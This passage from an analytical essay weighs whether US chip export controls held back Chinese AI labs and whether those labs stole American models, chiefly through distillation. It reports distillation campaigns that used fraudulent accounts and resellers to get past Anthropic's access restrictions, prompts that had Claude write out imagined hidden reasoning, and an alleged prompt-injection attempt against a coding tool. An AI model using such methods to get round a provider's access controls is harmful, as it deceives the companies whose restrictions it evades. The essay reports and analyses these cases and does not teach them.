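The argument that the controls backfired is stronger. Slow links between chips gave DeepSeek a reason to write unusually efficient software, which it published for every other Chinese lab to use. The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. This was Huang's main objection to the controls, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made the same case. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was less worried than before about China's lack of advanced chips. Huawei now expects its next AI chip in the first quarter of 2027, nine months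 ahead of schedule, and DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips.

Some of this would have happened anyway. American labs, which face no export controls, also work hard on efficiency because cheaper training lets them build better models. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, seven years before the controls. The controls probably sped up Huawei's progress by guaranteeing it buyers, but it's hard to believe Beijing would have been content to depend on Nvidia.

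The best evidence that the controls still limit Chinese labs is the trouble they go to for Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. The analyst Poe Zhao said in China Money Network that training on Chinese chips usually takes more time and engineering. After releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot reportedly paused new paid sign-ups because it lacked the computing power to serve more customers.

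The pause is weaker evidence than it looks, because popular AI products often outgrow their hardware. OpenAI stopped new sign-ups for ChatGPT's paid plan in November 2023, when it had far better access to Nvidia's chips than Moonshot has now. But OpenAI could order more of the best chips, while Moonshot has to rent chips abroad, buy weaker ones or break the law.

Controls also limit some uses of chips much better than others. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4 Pro's final training run needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months. That is about a thousandth of the two million chips in Epoch AI's estimate, so enforcement could improve enormously and still miss enough chips for such a run. Serving millions of users, or testing hundreds of ideas before the final run, takes many more chips and is harder to do in secret. If the aim was to stop China from training strong models, the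 controls have failed. They have done better at making computing power scarce and expensive for Chinese labs, which may be part of why those labs remain some months behind.

### Musk's forecast about electricity

Musk expects this scarcity to end. In January 2026 he predicted on Peter Diamandis's podcast that China would far exceed the rest of the world in AI computing power, mainly because he thought China's electricity output could reach three times that of the United States that year. He also expected China to solve its chip problem.

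China generates far more electricity than the United States, but the figure given for its advantage is too high. China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024 and the United States about 4,400, a ratio of 2.3 that would rise to about 2.4 in 2026 at recent growth rates. American companies struggle to get enough power. Satya Nadella said in late 2025 that Microsoft could end up with chips in storage because it had nowhere to plug them in.

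China has the opposite problem. Suppose that two million advanced chips each draw 2 kilowatts, including cooling:

2,000,000 × 2 kW × 8,760 hours ≈ 35 terawatt-hours a year

That is about 0.35% of China's output, so China could power many times more chips than it can get. Cheap electricity doesn't save much money. Unemployment Labs puts the cost of a Blackwell chip at roughly $70,000. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering it for four years would cost about $5,600.

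Electricity can make up for less efficient chips. Wu expects Chinese companies to use larger numbers of domestic chips and "pay for it in power and cost", which they can afford because power is cheap and the state subsidises the chips. But if a Chinese chip does a third of the work of an Nvidia chip, China's factories have to make three to replace each Nvidia chip. Musk's forecast therefore depends mostly on how many good chips Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, can produce. Until they can make enough, much of Chinese labs' computing power will be in places like Malaysia, where the labs can't draw on China's electricity supply.

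## Whether Chinese labs stole American AI

People who accused China of stealing American AI meant different things. Some meant breaking into a company's computer systems. Others meant copying secret files, such as source code or a model's weights (its trained parameters), which an employee can do without breaking in. Most meant distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers, in this case obtained through a paid service such as ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using those answers to train rival models.

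There is good evidence that several Chinese labs distilled American models on a large scale. Nobody has published evidence that DeepSeek broke into an American lab or copied its files. Nobody has yet proved that DeepSeek deliberately distilled OpenAI's models to make R1.

### The accusations of January 2025

OpenAI told the Financial Times in late January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. David Sacks then told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of it. He was describing OpenAI's evidence, so the two statements amounted to one accusation. Sacks gave no details, and *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI also declined to give any. Outsiders therefore couldn't examine the evidence.

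Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, went much further at his Senate hearing on 29 January. "They stole things, they broke in, they've taken our IP," he said, according to Rev's transcript, *Howard Lutnick Confirmation Hearing*. He offered no evidence, and Senator Ted Budd moved on without asking what DeepSeek had broken into. Lutnick also complained that DeepSeek had relied on Meta's "open platform", but Meta publishes its Llama models so that other developers can build on them. Senator Eric Schmitt more cautiously raised distillation as one possible explanation. No known post from Nawfal's account repeats any of these accusations.

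The Washington Times (2025) reported that some users had meanwhile found DeepSeek's chatbot calling itself ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of theft, because the web was by then full of ChatGPT's answers, and a model can pick up the name from web pages even if its developer never used OpenAI's service.

### What distillation could have added to R1

DeepSeek's main method for teaching a model to reason did not need a teacher. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they first trained a model called R1-Zero by trial and error. They took the base version of V3, gave it problems with checkable answers and had it attempt each one 16 times. A program gave each attempt a score *r* of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, plus a reward for using the correct format. The training software then compared each attempt with the others on the same problem:

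A = (*r* − average of the 16 scores) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 scores

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. Leaving the format reward aside, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt has an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

Training R1-Zero required problems and an answer key, but no answers from OpenAI. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, so R1-Zero was almost as good at this kind of mathematics without any training on worked examples after pre-training.

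The base model still matters because if all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns nothing about how to solve it. V3 therefore had to be able to solve some problems already, and OpenAI's models may have helped with that indirectly. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The same is probably true of most models trained on recent web pages, including American ones.

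Deliberate distillation could have helped more in the later stages. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek started R1's training with thousands of cleaned-up examples of it. People rewrote some of these examples in a conversational style, and a language model that DeepSeek didn't name rewrote more. DeepSeek later used about 800,000 further examples. About 600,000 came from an intermediate version of R1, and most of the rest came from the data and methods DeepSeek had used for V3.

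These stages, which also included more trial and error, made R1 a much better assistant. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and R1 87.6%. R1's competitive programming rating was 2,029, compared with 1,444 for R1-Zero. If DeepSeek secretly used OpenAI's answers as examples, those answers could have contributed to these gains, but they would explain little of R1's ability in mathematics.

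DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of the *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported. In the paper itself, DeepSeek makes a narrower denial, that it did not intentionally include text from OpenAI's models in the final phase of pre-training V3's base model. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders can't check either statement.

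Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek's denial was true. But he said other labs' attempts to reproduce the method suggested that it probably worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. These attempts are the best evidence in DeepSeek's favour because they don't depend on its word, though DeepSeek might still have used OpenAI's answers to save time, even if it didn't need them.

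### Anthropic's 24,000 accounts

More specific accusations came in February 2026. OpenAI told the House China committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies' shares were very unequal:

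| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate share | What the company was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 20.5% | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 78.5% | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses and account data, and traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A lab can get training examples this way even when a company hides its model's real reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1.

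Anthropic did not publish its logs, so outsiders have to trust its attributions. The attributions are probably right, because Anthropic described several kinds of evidence and OpenAI reported similar conduct. MiniMax also moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, which is hard to explain as ordinary use.

DeepSeek was the most famous of the three companies, but it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If each exchange was as long as the average example in R1's set of 800,000, about 5,355 tokens, the total would be:

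150,000 × 5,355 ≈ 800 million tokens

That is about 0.005% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, far too little to build a general model. It could still be enough to teach an existing model a particular skill, since R1's first set of reasoning examples numbered only in the thousands. Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's campaign, so we can't tell whether any of it came early enough to help R1.

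### The US government's accusations

Officials often said "steal" without explaining what they meant. In January 2026 the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote that DeepSeek "steals intellectual property from frontier U.S. AI firms". In April Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, was more precise, accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation (WYSU, 2026).

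Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions a former Google engineer whom the Justice Department indicted in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. A jury convicted the engineer, Linwei Ding, in January 2026, in a case unrelated to DeepSeek.

The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They accused Z.ai, for example, of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The allegation closest to hacking was that MiniMax had tried to slip instructions into the text that Anthropic's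 coding tool reads, a technique called prompt injection. That is very different from breaking into Anthropic's servers and copying Claude's weights.

The agencies dated DeepSeek's campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok to late 2024. DeepSeek released V3 that December after a training run of about two months, so the campaigns probably began too late to contribute much to V3's pre-training. They could have helped with R1 and later models.

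The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 left out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had never claimed that the figure included data costs, and the answers themselves may have cost very little. Anthropic has charged $15 per million output tokens for its mid-range Sonnet models. At that price, 800 million tokens would cost about $12,000, and all 16 million exchanges, if they were equally long, about $1.3 million. A lab that distils saves far more than that by not having to do all the research that made the stronger model good.

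On Beijing's role, the agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

### How much distillation explains

The agencies claimed that distillation was at the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

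Their remarks appear in a Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Distillation was common, and researchers often described it openly. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. The government documents encourage distillation but don't instruct companies to distil American models.

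These examples fit the two insiders' account better than the official's. In both projects, the researchers used American outputs to improve models that had already been built. Anthropic's figures also suggest that the number of exchanges with Claude doesn't determine how good a lab's models are. MiniMax had almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but Moonshot's Kimi models came closest to the American leaders. The comparison is rough because Anthropic could count only its own traffic and some exchanges are much more useful than others.

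Distillation probably helps Chinese labs catch up faster after each American release. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it appeals to labs short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query many times. But testing the official's stronger claim would require comparing models trained with and without the American outputs, and nobody has published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model.

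### Whether distillation is theft

At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is indeed standard, and it is not itself illegal. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate" and notes that labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

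American companies probably do not own their models' answers. *It Wasn't Me* (2025), by scholars at Princeton's CITP, points out that the US Copyright Office protects a model's output only if a human contributed enough to it. That would favour the person who wrote the prompt over the company that built the model. OpenAI could still argue that a customer broke its terms of service, but Manoel Horta Ribeiro, one of the scholars, thought it was unclear whether those terms mattered.

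Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. The New York Times claims that OpenAI used its articles without permission, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, responded to the February accusation by claiming that Anthropic had itself stolen training data. The US agencies later said that DeepSeek had targeted xAI's Grok, among other models.

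The critics have a good point about the word "theft". If a company may train on other people's articles without asking, it is hard to see why paying for a model's answers and training on them would be worse. Their response to the complaint about fraudulent accounts is weaker. Anthropic had refused to serve these labs, and the labs deceived it to get access, which is wrong whoever owns the answers.

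OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in the accusation, because cheap Chinese models compete with theirs. Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls, saying that Chinese progress depends partly on American models and so is poor evidence that the controls have failed. These interests give little reason to doubt Anthropic's count of accounts and exchanges, but more reason to be cautious about its claims of how much the exchanges helped, since its logs can't measure that.

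Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now also base products on Chinese open-weight models. Because the weights are public, the developers don't need fake accounts to use them.
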